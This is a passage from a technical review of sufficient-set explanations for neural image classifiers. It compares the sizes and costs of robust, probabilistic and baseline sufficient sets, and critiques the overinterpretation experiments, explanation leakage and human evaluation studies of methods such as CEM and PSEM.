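| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 224.4 (13.7 s) | 179.5 (28.4 s) |
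| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 113.5 (33.8 s) | 100.8 (42.0 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 332.7 (9.3 s) | 333.6 (149.7 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 322.4 (138.1 s) | 355.8 (251.0 s) |

In the FAME paper's experiments, FAME gave smaller sets than VeriX+ on three of the four networks, including 29% smaller sets on the convolutional MNIST network. But the VeriX+ paper reports smaller sets than FAME's on both MNIST networks. Both papers averaged over the non-robust images among 100 test images, though they may have used different images or solver limits. Until someone explains the gap, FAME's size advantage on MNIST is doubtful.

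FAME's advantage in speed is clearer. Without the exact step, it took 5.6 seconds to find a set of 122.1 pixels on average on the convolutional MNIST network. On the convolutional traffic-sign network it took 7.4 seconds, and the exact step then took another 131 seconds and removed no more pixels.

FAME also handled a compact residual network for CIFAR-10, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. With ε = 2/255, the first round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated refinement freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image. The other 548 pixels, more than half the image, must stay fixed while the freed pixels change by less than 1%.

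The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, even though the extra step can't reduce the number freed. The results for the fully connected traffic-sign network are similarly puzzling, since the sets average 243 features after one round but 333 after refinement. The averages may cover different images.

### Why the sets are so large

The masks that Suhail and colleagues trained for MNIST kept 8 to 16 pixels and blacked out the rest. FAME kept 114 pixels and let the rest change by up to 5% of the brightness range. The networks differ, so the ratio of these counts means little, but why would FAME need to keep more pixels when the others change less?

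The main reason is that the free pixels can all change in the worst direction at once. Suppose 700 free pixels each have a weight of $w$ or $-w$. If each pixel changes by ε in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about $26w\varepsilon$ (26 is roughly the square root of 700). If each changes in its worst direction, the score falls by $700w\varepsilon$. A blacked-out background is just one image, and nobody chose it to defeat the classifier. Training against random noise, as Suhail and colleagues did, is also a much weaker test than searching for the worst case.

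The size of an ε-bounded set therefore depends heavily on how sensitive the network is to such coordinated changes. Wu and colleagues trained a second MNIST network on adversarial examples, which makes a network less sensitive to them. For correctly classified digits, the average set fell from 177 to 128 pixels, and the share of digits that needed no fixed pixels rose from 4% to 52%. For misclassified digits, the original network's sets averaged 399 pixels. The team suggests using set size to warn of mistakes and unfamiliar images. That seems sensible, but it treats size as a measure of how secure the decision is, not of how much evidence the network used.

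Implementations usually set a time limit for the verifier. If it runs out before the verifier settles whether a pixel can be left out, the pixel stays in the explanation, so explanations can include unnecessary pixels. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested this on convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLU units. The average explanation had 452 pixels on MNIST, more than half the image, and took about four hours. On CIFAR-10 it had 731 pixels and took seven hours. These averages cover only three images per dataset, but in all of them the verifier kept every pixel because it ran out of time, without finding a single counterexample.

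The paper's remedy is to leave undecided pixels free during later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On MNIST, the explanations then averaged 457 pixels, 207 with a counterexample and 249 undecided, and took 74 minutes. But a counterexample found this way doesn't prove that a pixel is necessary, because it may also depend on changes to undecided pixels, which the explanation keeps fixed. In the paper's nine-feature example, one feature is dispensable under the usual definition but counts as having a counterexample under the new one.

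These sets also include pixels where nothing is drawn. In *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), the explanation of a handwritten 2 contains the digit's outline and some background pixels that could affect the prediction. *VeriX+*, a later paper by Wu and colleagues, explains the central pixels kept for another 2 by saying that turning them from black to white might produce an 8. The verifier's result is narrower than this natural reading, which describes what a PN would show. At ε = 0.05 the verifier never turned a black pixel white, and it established only that brightening those pixels slightly, combined with slight changes elsewhere, might change the class.

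### Holding the decision most of the time

Between one baseline and all possible values lies probabilistic sufficiency. Here the other pixels take random values, and the class must survive with at least some probability δ. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls such a kept set "δ-relevant". For the toy image, with the free pixels drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the standards compare as follows:

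| Standard | Subset-minimal kept sets |
|---|---|
| Black baseline | {1} and {2, 3} |
| Survives with probability 0.5 | {1}, {4} and {2, 3} |
| Survives with probability 0.95 | {1, 4} and {2, 4} |
| Survives every value | {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} |

The PP {1} keeps the class in only 52.5% of random fillings. {2, 4} keeps it in 97.3% and fails only if pixels 1 and 3 are both nearly black. A user who doesn't expect an adversary might reasonably prefer it to {2, 3, 4}. However, the percentages depend on how the fillings are distributed, and uniform noise looks nothing like the rest of a photograph.

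With random fillings, adding pixels to a working set can again make it fail. Suppose pixel 4 has a brightness of 0.8, so that the image scores 0.4 and is still an A. Fixing {1} again preserves the decision in 52.5% of fillings, but fixing {1, 4} preserves it in only 4%, because pixel 4 is then held at a value that counts against A. Removing pixels one at a time therefore no longer guarantees a subset-minimal result. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes sets from which no single feature can be removed from sets that are truly subset-minimal. For decision trees and some similar classifiers, the first kind can be found in polynomial time, while finding the second also requires an oracle for NP problems.

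For neural networks, minimum sets are hard to find under every definition, but not equally hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved these results for ReLU networks:

| Sufficiency | Finding a minimum set | What checking one set involves |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | one run of the network |
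| Robust | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | ruling out every counterexample |
| Probabilistic | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard | measuring how many fillings keep the class |

Computer scientists generally believe that the last two classes are much harder than NP. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues had already shown that the probabilistic problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete for Boolean circuits, which take only zeros and ones. They also studied an easier version in which the method only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short by some margin γ. Random sampling can do this reliably, so checking a set becomes easy, but finding one is still hard.

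Even finding a nearly minimum set is hard in the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of variables and $\alpha$ is any positive number. For 784 variables and $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor is about 400, while simply keeping the whole image guarantees a factor of 784. The theorem rules out only guarantees that hold for every possible circuit, so a search could still do well on trained networks and ordinary images.

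### Training a network to report its own sufficient set

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to produce the explanation along with the prediction. Their method, sufficient subset training, gives the network a second output with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature. Features above a threshold form the kept set $S$. During training, the network classifies the full input, then a copy in which everything outside $S$ has other values, and the method minimises

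$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second rewards giving the altered copy the same class as the original. The third is the L1 norm of the second output, which keeps $S$ small. The replacement values determine the kind of sufficiency. They can be a fixed baseline, random draws, or values produced by an adversarial attack that changes only the features outside $S$.

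Bassan and colleagues report that this produced concise and faithful sets far faster than searching an ordinary network, with comparable accuracy. It also makes masked inputs familiar to the network. But even the adversarial version doesn't prove that a set is sufficient, because an attack can miss a counterexample that exists. A verifier would still have to check each set.

As with any retraining, the result explains the new network, not one already in use. The network could also learn a code, because it both chooses the set and classifies the pixels it keeps. For example, keeping a pixel near the top could mean 3 and keeping one near the bottom could mean 5. Both the faithfulness term and the size term would reward this. The set would be small and sufficient, but it wouldn't show what made the network choose 3 for the full image.

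### Concepts in place of pixels

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply the abductive definition to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each word into a direction in the classifier's internal representation. They erase a concept from an image by removing its direction from the image's representation. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the class no matter which of the others are erased.

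"Harbour" alone was sufficient for some photographs of ships, and "forest" alone was sufficient for some of deer. These explanations are much easier to read than 114 scattered pixels, and they suggest that the classifier may be relying on the background. The team also counted how often each explanation occurred across a group of images and found that a few short ones covered most of the group.

With $n$ concepts, checking a set of $k$ means trying $2^{n-k}$ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues replace these checks with a single test that erases all the other concepts at once. The test is valid only if restoring a concept never changes the class away from the original. This condition fails for pixels in image classifiers, as the ladybug example showed, but the paper gives some experimental support for it with concepts.

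Even if the rule holds, "whatever the others are" covers only the concepts on the list, each either present or erased. One of the erasure methods keeps the representation as close to the original as possible, so anything not on the list stays in place during every test. If a ship's hull isn't on the list, "harbour" might be sufficient only because the hull was present in every test.

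## Sufficient sets that mean nothing to people

A PP can be enough for a classifier to reach its decision and still contain nothing that people recognise. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier makes a confident decision from parts of an image in which people see nothing relevant to the class. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which doctors tend to place beside lesions they already suspect. Anyone who looks at that explanation can see the ruler and recognise it as a bad reason for a diagnosis, but many of the sets in their own experiments are much harder to make sense of.

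### Fifty-one pixels

The team's main experiments used CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 1,024 pixels each and fall into ten classes, such as ships and birds. They trained three kinds of convolutional network and ran SIS with a 99% confidence threshold. SIS repeatedly removes the least useful pixel. The resulting sets contained 22 to 26 pixels on average.

To compare sets of equal size, they then kept the last 5% of pixels to survive in each image, which is 51 pixels, and replaced the rest with the dataset's mean colour. The networks, which had trained only on whole images, scored as follows:

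| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were even slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the whole images, by 1 to 4 percentage points on average.

The first two columns match closely partly because SIS keeps the pixels that support whatever class the network predicted for the whole image, right or wrong. If the search succeeds, the network predicts the same class from those pixels, so its accuracy stays the same. The experiment does show that 51 pixels are nearly always enough to reproduce the prediction.

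People did far worse. Four volunteers classified 100 of these images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on whole images. The team suspects that colour explains why the volunteers beat guessing, since blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

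Neither the volunteers nor the networks had been trained on masked images, so training doesn't explain the gap. But the search chose pixels to suit the networks, and someone choosing 51 pixels to suit people would probably have traced the object's outline. The volunteers also weren't shown randomly chosen pixels, so we don't know whether objects are harder to recognise from the selected pixels than from a random 51.

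Another possible explanation is that the networks are overconfident, which would make 99% confidence easy to reach. The team therefore recalibrated them so that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The average set stayed very small for the ResNets, growing from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but this is weak evidence because only 23 test images still reached 99%.

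### Plates, bamboo and sky

On ImageNet, the team used the faster gradient version of SIS with a 90% confidence threshold. Inception v3 needed 9.1% of an image on average, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. These averages cover only the 23,080 validation images, fewer than half, that the network classified with at least 90% confidence when given the full image.

For a pizza, the kept pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for traffic lights and street signs they came from the sky. The team calls these sets nonsensical too, but bamboo is a different kind of evidence from 51 scattered pixels because people know that pandas and bamboo go together. It looks more like the ruler in the skin photographs. Nobody tested whether people could classify the ImageNet sets.

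The kept pixels were concentrated near the borders of the photographs, which the team interprets as heavy reliance on backgrounds by the network. Some of this concentration may come from the search, since the gradient version also favoured the borders on CIFAR-10, while plain SIS did not.

The result also varies between networks. Inception v3 classified 73.9% of the photographs correctly from a selected 10% of their pixels, close to its 77.2% on whole images. A ResNet50 classified only 45.1% correctly from its own selected 10% and 68.4% from 20%, compared with 76.1% on whole images.

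### A fault in the network or a product of the search?

Carter and colleagues treat these sets as evidence of a fault that could matter in a self-driving car or a hospital. But Luss and Dhurandhar, who developed PSEM, regard a classifier's answers on very sparse PPs as "garbage in, garbage out", because it has to put even a blank image into some class. They add that the classifier may not have used a PP's pixels when it classified the original photograph.

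The second point is right, and it applies to every PP. The first doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results very well. A network has to choose a class, but it doesn't have to be 99% confident. The random 5% sets show the result of a forced choice. On a second test set with equally many images in each of the ten classes, ResNet20 scored exactly 10.00% on random sets in every run, which suggests that it gave every image the same class. On the selected sets, it chose the correct class more than 80% of the time.

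The search is a more plausible cause. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and a search for the most effective choice may well find one that triggers the classification by accident, much as an adversarial attack does. The team argues that adversarial attacks alter pixels, while these sets contain only unaltered ones. The 5% of pixels that remain are indeed unaltered, but the mask overwrites the other 95%, and a search can create shapes by choosing which pixels to overwrite. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) guards against this by dividing the image into coarse patches, typically in a 7 × 7 grid, and keeping or removing whole patches.

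The sets were also specific to one network. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. Another ResNet18, trained on the same data from different initial weights, got only 25.8% on the same pixels. A ResNet20 got 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns to rely on different ones. But we would see the same results if most of each set's effect came from accidents of one network's weights.

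Kelly and colleagues found something similar when they compared 15 ImageNet models, whose kept sets averaged between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the model. They took the best model from each of five architectures and measured how much the sets for the same photograph overlapped, using the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no shared pixels and 1 for identical sets. The averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in size explain only part of the low overlap. If EVA Giant's sets lay entirely inside Inception V4's, which are about four times as large, the coefficient for that pair would be about 0.38, but it was 0.14.

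Luss and Dhurandhar would remove accidental sets by requiring a gradual path from the full image to the explanation. SIS already follows a very gradual path, though, one pixel at a time, and it still ends at sets that people can't read. (The comparison isn't exact, because SIS doesn't require the class to hold at every step.)

Researchers also disagree about what explanations are for. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful explanation should look meaningless, and that a method that steers explanations towards human expectations may hide the fault. CEM's autoencoder does this mildly by thickening strokes beyond what the network needed. Luss and Dhurandhar cite the opposite argument, that users often care more about persistent patterns in the data than about the quirks of one model.

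On both positions, it matters whether the meaningless sets are patterns in the data or quirks of a model. If they are patterns in the data, other networks should be able to learn them.

### Can a new network learn from the sets?

To test this, the team trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training image, then tested them on the selected 5% in each test image. Accuracy was 92% to 95%, almost as high as for networks trained and tested on whole images. With random 5% sets for both training and testing, it was only 50% to 54%. The team concluded that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in CIFAR-10. This matters because they count a set as overinterpretation only if it generalises to test data.

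They also trained each kind of network on pixels that another kind had selected, and this is where the argument starts to look weaker. In the table, the second column gives the selecting network's accuracy on whole images, and the last three give the new networks' accuracy on the selected pixels:

| Selected by | Its own accuracy | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
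| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network is trained on them. A ResNet20 scores 94.9% on the twentieth of each image that the ResNet18 selected, but only 92.5% on whole images.

The likely explanation is that the ResNet18 has already done the classifying. It made a prediction from each whole test image, and the search kept the pixels that supported that prediction. The new network only has to recover the prediction to match the ResNet18's accuracy. As a precaution, the team selected pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one, which keeps the true labels from leaking into the test images. But the predictions still leak, and they are right about 95% of the time.

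### How a choice of pixels gives the class away

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give this problem a precise form. Let $x_v$ be the values of the features in a set $v$, let $y$ be the label, and let $E_v = 1$ mean that the explanation method chose $v$. An explanation is "encoding" if the choice reveals something about the label that the values don't:

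$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

Their example has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ 90% of the time. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ 90% of the time. The explanation keeps $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, and never shows $c$.

The value of $a$ alone can predict the label with 70% accuracy. Someone who also knows that the method chose to show $a$ can infer that $c$ is 1, which raises the accuracy to 90%, as high as with all three bits. A network retrained on these explanations would learn to make the same inference from the position of the remaining bit, so the explanation would look complete even though it leaves out a bit that matters.

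Puli and colleagues prove that a standard test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) gives this explanation the best possible score. ROAR deletes the important features, trains a new network on the rest and measures how far accuracy falls, which is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that trains two networks together, one to select pixels and one to classify the image from those pixels. The method reached 96% accuracy on MNIST with a single pixel per image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the first network must have encoded the digit in the pixel's position.

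SIS doesn't train anything to send messages, so any code in its sets would have to arise by accident. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen. A ResNet-18 trained only on masks from ordinary heat-map methods on CIFAR-10, without the photographs' colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. People who evaluate heat maps now know this problem well, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a test designed to reduce this kind of leakage from masks.

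Some of these masks' accuracy may come from following the outlines of objects, which people could also see. The SIS sets have no visible outline, but the choice of pixels could still encode the class, because choosing 51 pixels out of 1,024 can convey up to 288 bits and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3.

One result from Carter and colleagues counts against the simplest kind of code, in which the exact positions of the selected pixels give away the prediction. When they randomly shifted and mirrored the selected pixels during training, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the new networks can't have depended much on exact positions. The networks could still have used the pixels' colours or their arrangement relative to each other. For example, if a search keeps the bluest pixels whenever the original network predicts "ship", the selection gives away the prediction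 even though every pixel comes from the image.

Repeating the masks-only test with SIS sets would help settle this. So would training a network on random 5% sets, where there is no code to learn, and then testing it on the selected ones. Jethani and colleagues use random masks this way in their evaluation method, EVAL-X. The overinterpretation team trained networks on random 5% sets but reported their accuracy only on other random sets and on whole images.

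A more thorough solution is to change how the pixels are selected. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) picks features in rounds, basing each choice only on values it has already revealed, so its choices can't leak information about hidden features. SIS instead starts from the whole image.

On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached a surprisingly high 64.5% accuracy when the team trained and tested it on a random 10% of the pixels. It reached 71.4% on selected pixels, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on selection. But a random 10% of a photograph is still meaningful, because it contains about 8,900 pixels, as many as a 95 × 95 thumbnail, spread over both the object and the background. The result therefore doesn't show that borders or backgrounds alone are enough.

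The ResNet50 results are harder to reconcile with the team's interpretation. On the pixels that the original ResNet50 had selected, new ResNet50s reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with only 45.1% for the original. The new networks had been trained on masked images, which surely helped, so we can't infer from their accuracy how the original network used those pixels.

### Do mistakes rest on fewer pixels or more?

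Studies disagree on whether smaller sufficient sets go with mistakes, as one might expect if a small set is a bad sign. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made their sets larger. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the average set was larger for misclassified images in all 15 models. After adjusting for differences between the models, the gap was 2.6% of the image area.

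The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 500 ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes |
| Networks | 3 convolutional | 15, both convolutional and transformer |
| Images included | those above a confidence threshold | all |
| What a set must achieve | the same confidence threshold | the same top class |
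| Search | SIS, removes single pixels | ReX, adds pixels in a fixed order |
| Sets for mistakes | smaller | larger |

The threshold could matter a lot because it determines which mistakes are counted. At 99%, only confident mistakes remain, and small misleading patterns may cause these. Without a threshold, the mistakes include photographs for which the network scored two classes almost equally. Masking can easily change which of the two scores higher, so ReX may have to restore more of the image. However, the CIFAR-10 result held at every threshold the team tried, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

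The search algorithm affects the size of the sets. With ReX, Inception v3 needed 23.9% of an image to recover the original class. With the gradient version of SIS, it needed only 9.1% to reach 90% confidence, which is a much stricter requirement. Some of this gap comes from the choice of images, because the 9.1% figure excludes photographs on which the network was unsure. But the gap also suggests that many of ReX's sets are far from minimal. If an image is ambiguous, ReX may rank its pixels poorly and return a large set even though a small one exists.

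The data differ too. An ImageNet "mistake" is sometimes a matter of opinion, as with a photograph labelled "home theater" that two ConvNeXt models classified as "television". There were also only about 50 to 100 mistakes per model to study. The CIFAR-10 comparison covers just three networks, all convolutional. Running the gradient version of SIS on the ImageNet photographs, with and without a threshold, would show which of these differences matters.

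Until then, set size is a doubtful warning sign of likely errors. Kelly and colleagues suggest checking it after each classification, but an unusually large set would be suspicious with their method and an unusually small one would be suspicious on CIFAR-10.

### Ensembles, dropout and newer networks

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to average the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s was more accurate than a single one (96.1% compared with 95.2%), and its sufficient sets were larger. The second was input dropout, which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing. It lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points on ordinary images but raised it by 5 to 6 points on images with blur, noise and other corruptions. It also made the sufficient sets larger.

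The team counts larger sets as an improvement because people recognised more images when they saw more pixels. But adding almost any pixels would help people recognise an image, and the team didn't ask people to classify the ensembles' sets. An ensemble's set draws on those of its members, so it may just combine several meaningless sets into a bigger one. The better accuracy on corrupted images is stronger evidence that dropout helps, though it doesn't show that the network now uses features people would recognise.

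Even a network trained against adversarial attacks had sufficient sets that looked meaningless. In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem" and suggests photographing objects against uninformative backgrounds. This might well stop a network from recognising pandas by the bamboo in the background, but it is less clear that it would help with the scattered pixels on CIFAR-10, since two ResNet18s trained on the same data responded so differently to them.

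There is little evidence on newer networks. The overinterpretation paper shows one example from a vision transformer, and its set looks much like the convolutional networks' sets. The 15-model comparison is the closest thing to a larger follow-up, and it includes ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA models with up to about a billion parameters. Their sets covered only 5% to 8% of the image, which Kelly and colleagues describe as "myopic" and a possible sign of overfitting. Yet these models were among the most accurate in the study, at 88% to 89%, while the Inception models kept 23% to 25% of the image and scored 80% to 84%. If small sets meant overinterpretation, some of the most accurate models would overinterpret the most. Carter and colleagues avoid comparing set sizes between networks because the networks' confidence scores aren't on the same scale. Nobody seems to have repeated their human test or their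 retraining experiment on models like these.

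## How pertinent positives are tested

The usual score for PPs is validity, the share that the classifier assigns to the original class. CEM returns only images that have already passed this test, so a score below 100% would have pointed to a bug in the program. Validity was 100% for the digits, invoices and brain scans in the CEM paper, which is therefore no evidence that the explanations are good, although Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that CEM can be trusted to produce highly informative explanations.

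A score that covers only the pertinent positives a search returns leaves out the cases where the search finds none. In Luss and Dhurandhar's MNIST examples, CEM failed to find a minimal sufficient set for a handwritten 1. It would be more informative to report how often the search finds nothing.

Another cheap check, which a PP could fail, is to restore its dimmed pixels to their original brightness and classify the image again.

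### Other methods on the same scale

LIME and Grad-CAM scored far below CEM-MAF on validity for photographs of faces, but neither method guarantees a sufficient set. The low scores may also be weak evidence of how well they rank features. When Luss and Dhurandhar kept an average of 162 superpixels chosen by LIME, most of each photograph, the face classifier gave the original class only 52% of the time. Keeping 36 words that LIME chose from a newsgroup post preserved the class 95% of the time.

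Luss and Dhurandhar attribute this gap to faces being harder to classify. Masking probably contributes too, because a face with holes is unlike anything in the training data, while a post with some words missing still looks like a post.

One can avoid the problem by adding pixels in the order each method ranks them until the network predicts the original class again, as Kelly and Chockler did, and then comparing the sizes of the sets. Size is an ambiguous measure, however, because a smaller set contains fewer unneeded pixels but may also be stranger, working only because of a quirk in the network.

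Size also means little unless the set is sufficient for the classifier's prediction. Khadka and colleagues scored heat maps on complexity, which is lower when less of the image is highlighted. On vision transformers, XGrad-CAM had the lowest complexity, at 0.12, compared with 0.20 for their own method, DD-CAM. But when the classifier was given only the highlighted parts of the image, its confidence fell by an average of 86% with XGrad-CAM and 8% with DD-CAM.

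### Experts on invoices and brain scans

For the invoices, Dhurandhar and colleagues asked domain experts whether the features each method highlighted were suitable for producing the network's classification. The sample had 15 invoices from each of the three risk levels. LRP and LIME don't produce PPs, so the experts judged the features those methods marked as positively relevant. They accepted CEM's PPs in 90.3% of cases, LRP's features in 88.2% and LIME's in 86.6%. They also accepted CEM's PNs in 94.7% of cases, but the other methods have no equivalent.

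CEM's lead over LIME is less than two invoices out of 45, and its lead over LRP is less than one. A 90% acceptance rate in a sample of this size has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the order of the three methods. The percentages are also odd for 45 yes-or-no verdicts, because 40 out of 45 is 88.9% and 41 is 91.1%. Perhaps the team averaged over several experts or counted features separately.

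The task may also have been easy. In the paper's three examples, each invoice had only three or four recorded events, and the PP kept two or three of them. The PP for the high-risk invoice kept unusually high spending with the vendor, a risky type of goods and a PO box instead of a street address, and left out only a poor result on a financial index. There are only four ways to choose three of these four events, and an expert might have accepted several of them. Scoring randomly chosen events would have shown how much of the 90.3% came from CEM.

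Even a clear win would have shown only that experts find CEM's explanations plausible. They may approve of an explanation that lists well-known risk factors even if the network relied on something else.

The brain-imaging comparison is weaker still. The neural network used the strength of connections between brain regions to classify people as autistic or typical. It was right 61% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The team chose ten people, five from each predicted class, and checked which large-scale brain networks the highlighted connections belonged to. For four of the five people classified as autistic, CEM's PPs mostly involved the visual network, while LRP highlighted it in only two. Because earlier research had also found unusual connectivity there in autism, the team concluded that CEM was better.

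So the conclusion rests on a difference of two people. It also assumes that a good explanation of this classifier should match findings from neuroscience. The classifier is wrong about 39% of the time, so it may have learned something else, and a faithful explanation would then not match those findings.

The results from the ten people are also not independent pieces of evidence. The visual network dominated both the PPs of the autistic group and the PNs of the typical group, while the default mode network showed the reverse pattern. If the team's "single-layer" network had no hidden layer, its scores were linear, and one set of weights could produce both patterns, because the connections that count most towards "autistic" would be the best ones to keep for the autistic group and to add for the typical group.

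### Do people find PPs useful?

Luss and colleagues compared CEM-MAF with LIME and Grad-CAM in two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people who worked in information technology. Every participant completed 24 trials. In each trial, they saw a photograph of a face, the classifier's decision and one explanation, and rated how well the explanation helped them understand which features the classifier had used. They then saw a second explanation and rated how much it added.

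Participants in the first survey rated CEM-MAF slightly higher than the other two methods. In the second survey, which showed PPs and PNs separately, the advantage came mainly from the PNs, while PPs scored about the same as Grad-CAM.

Participants may have preferred PNs partly because each came with a short text, such as a note that makeup had been added. The other explanations were highlighted patches that participants had to interpret themselves. Luss and colleagues suggest adding text to the visual explanations, which would also help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the explanation type.

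The team limited LIME to as many superpixels as the PP had. This makes the comparison fair on size, but it may have hurt LIME, since participants found explanations with few superpixels less useful. That finding is also a problem for PPs, because their main claimed advantage is being small.

The larger problem is that participants could not check the explanations against the classifier, so their ratings measure whether they felt they understood it. Including some fake explanations, such as random patches of the face, would have shown how easily people get that feeling.

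### A task with right answers

Luss and Dhurandhar tested whether people could match explanations to the predictions they explained. They built two digit classifiers, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2%, and showed participants an explanation from each for the same handwritten digit. They told participants the two predictions, for example 6 and 5, and asked which network had predicted the 6. Participants could also answer that they couldn't tell. The survey covered ten digits, each explained using PSEM, CEM and LIME. Of about 50 people invited, 37 took part, all with quantitative backgrounds.

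They answered correctly 58.9% of the time with PSEM, 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with CEM. PSEM's lead over both LIME (p = 0.002) and CEM (p = 0.004) was statistically significant.

This is the best human evidence of the four studies because it tests what people can learn from an explanation. It favours PSEM's series of explanations over a single PP, however, and there are several possible reasons for that:

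- PSEM showed five images per network and CEM only one. Showing five CEM explanations with different sparsity penalties would have been a fairer comparison. One participant got eight of ten right with PSEM and six with CEM while mostly looking at PSEM's last image, so the path itself may not always be what helps.
- For one of the digits, a 3, neither CEM nor PSEM could find a minimal sufficient set for the weaker network. Participants could have used that as a clue without examining any strokes.
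- The p-values presumably reflect variation between participants. They don't show whether the result would hold for ten other digits.

"Cannot tell" counted as an incorrect answer, and it was especially common with LIME. If the participants who chose it had guessed instead, about half of their guesses would have been right, so the scores for LIME and CEM don't mean that people did worse than chance.

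### Insertion and deletion curves

Automatic tests can cover thousands of images without human participants. Insertion and deletion are two common ones for heat maps. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores pixels from the most to the least important. Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order. Both tests record the probability of the original class after each step, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A good ranking makes the probability rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion, so a higher score is better for insertion and a lower score is better for deletion.

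For the toy image (1, 1, 1, 0), ranking the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 gives these probabilities for class A:

| Pixels restored or removed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 97% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 93% | 20% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% |
| 4 | 97% | 8% |

The insertion area is 0.77 and the deletion area is 0.36. A PP doesn't rank its pixels, so applying the tests to {2, 3} requires making up a ranking that puts pixels 2 and 3 first, such as 2, 3, 1, 4. The areas are then 0.64 and 0.52, which are worse on both tests, even though {2, 3} is a valid PP. A PP scores better on insertion if it reaches the class with few pixels and if the network is more confident as pixels are added. Deletion measures whether the network needs the PP, but a PP only has to be sufficient, not necessary.

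Measures other than curves can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. "Sufficiency" is the drop in the class score when only the chosen features remain, and "comprehensiveness" is the drop when those features are removed. "Infidelity" applies to explanations that give each feature a number, and measures how badly those numbers predict changes in the score.

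The first two can disagree about PPs. For example, suppose three pixels are all white and the score is $2\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3 - 0.5$. Then {1} and {3} are both PPs.

| Kept set | Drop when only it remains | Drop when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0 |
| {3} | 2 | 1 |

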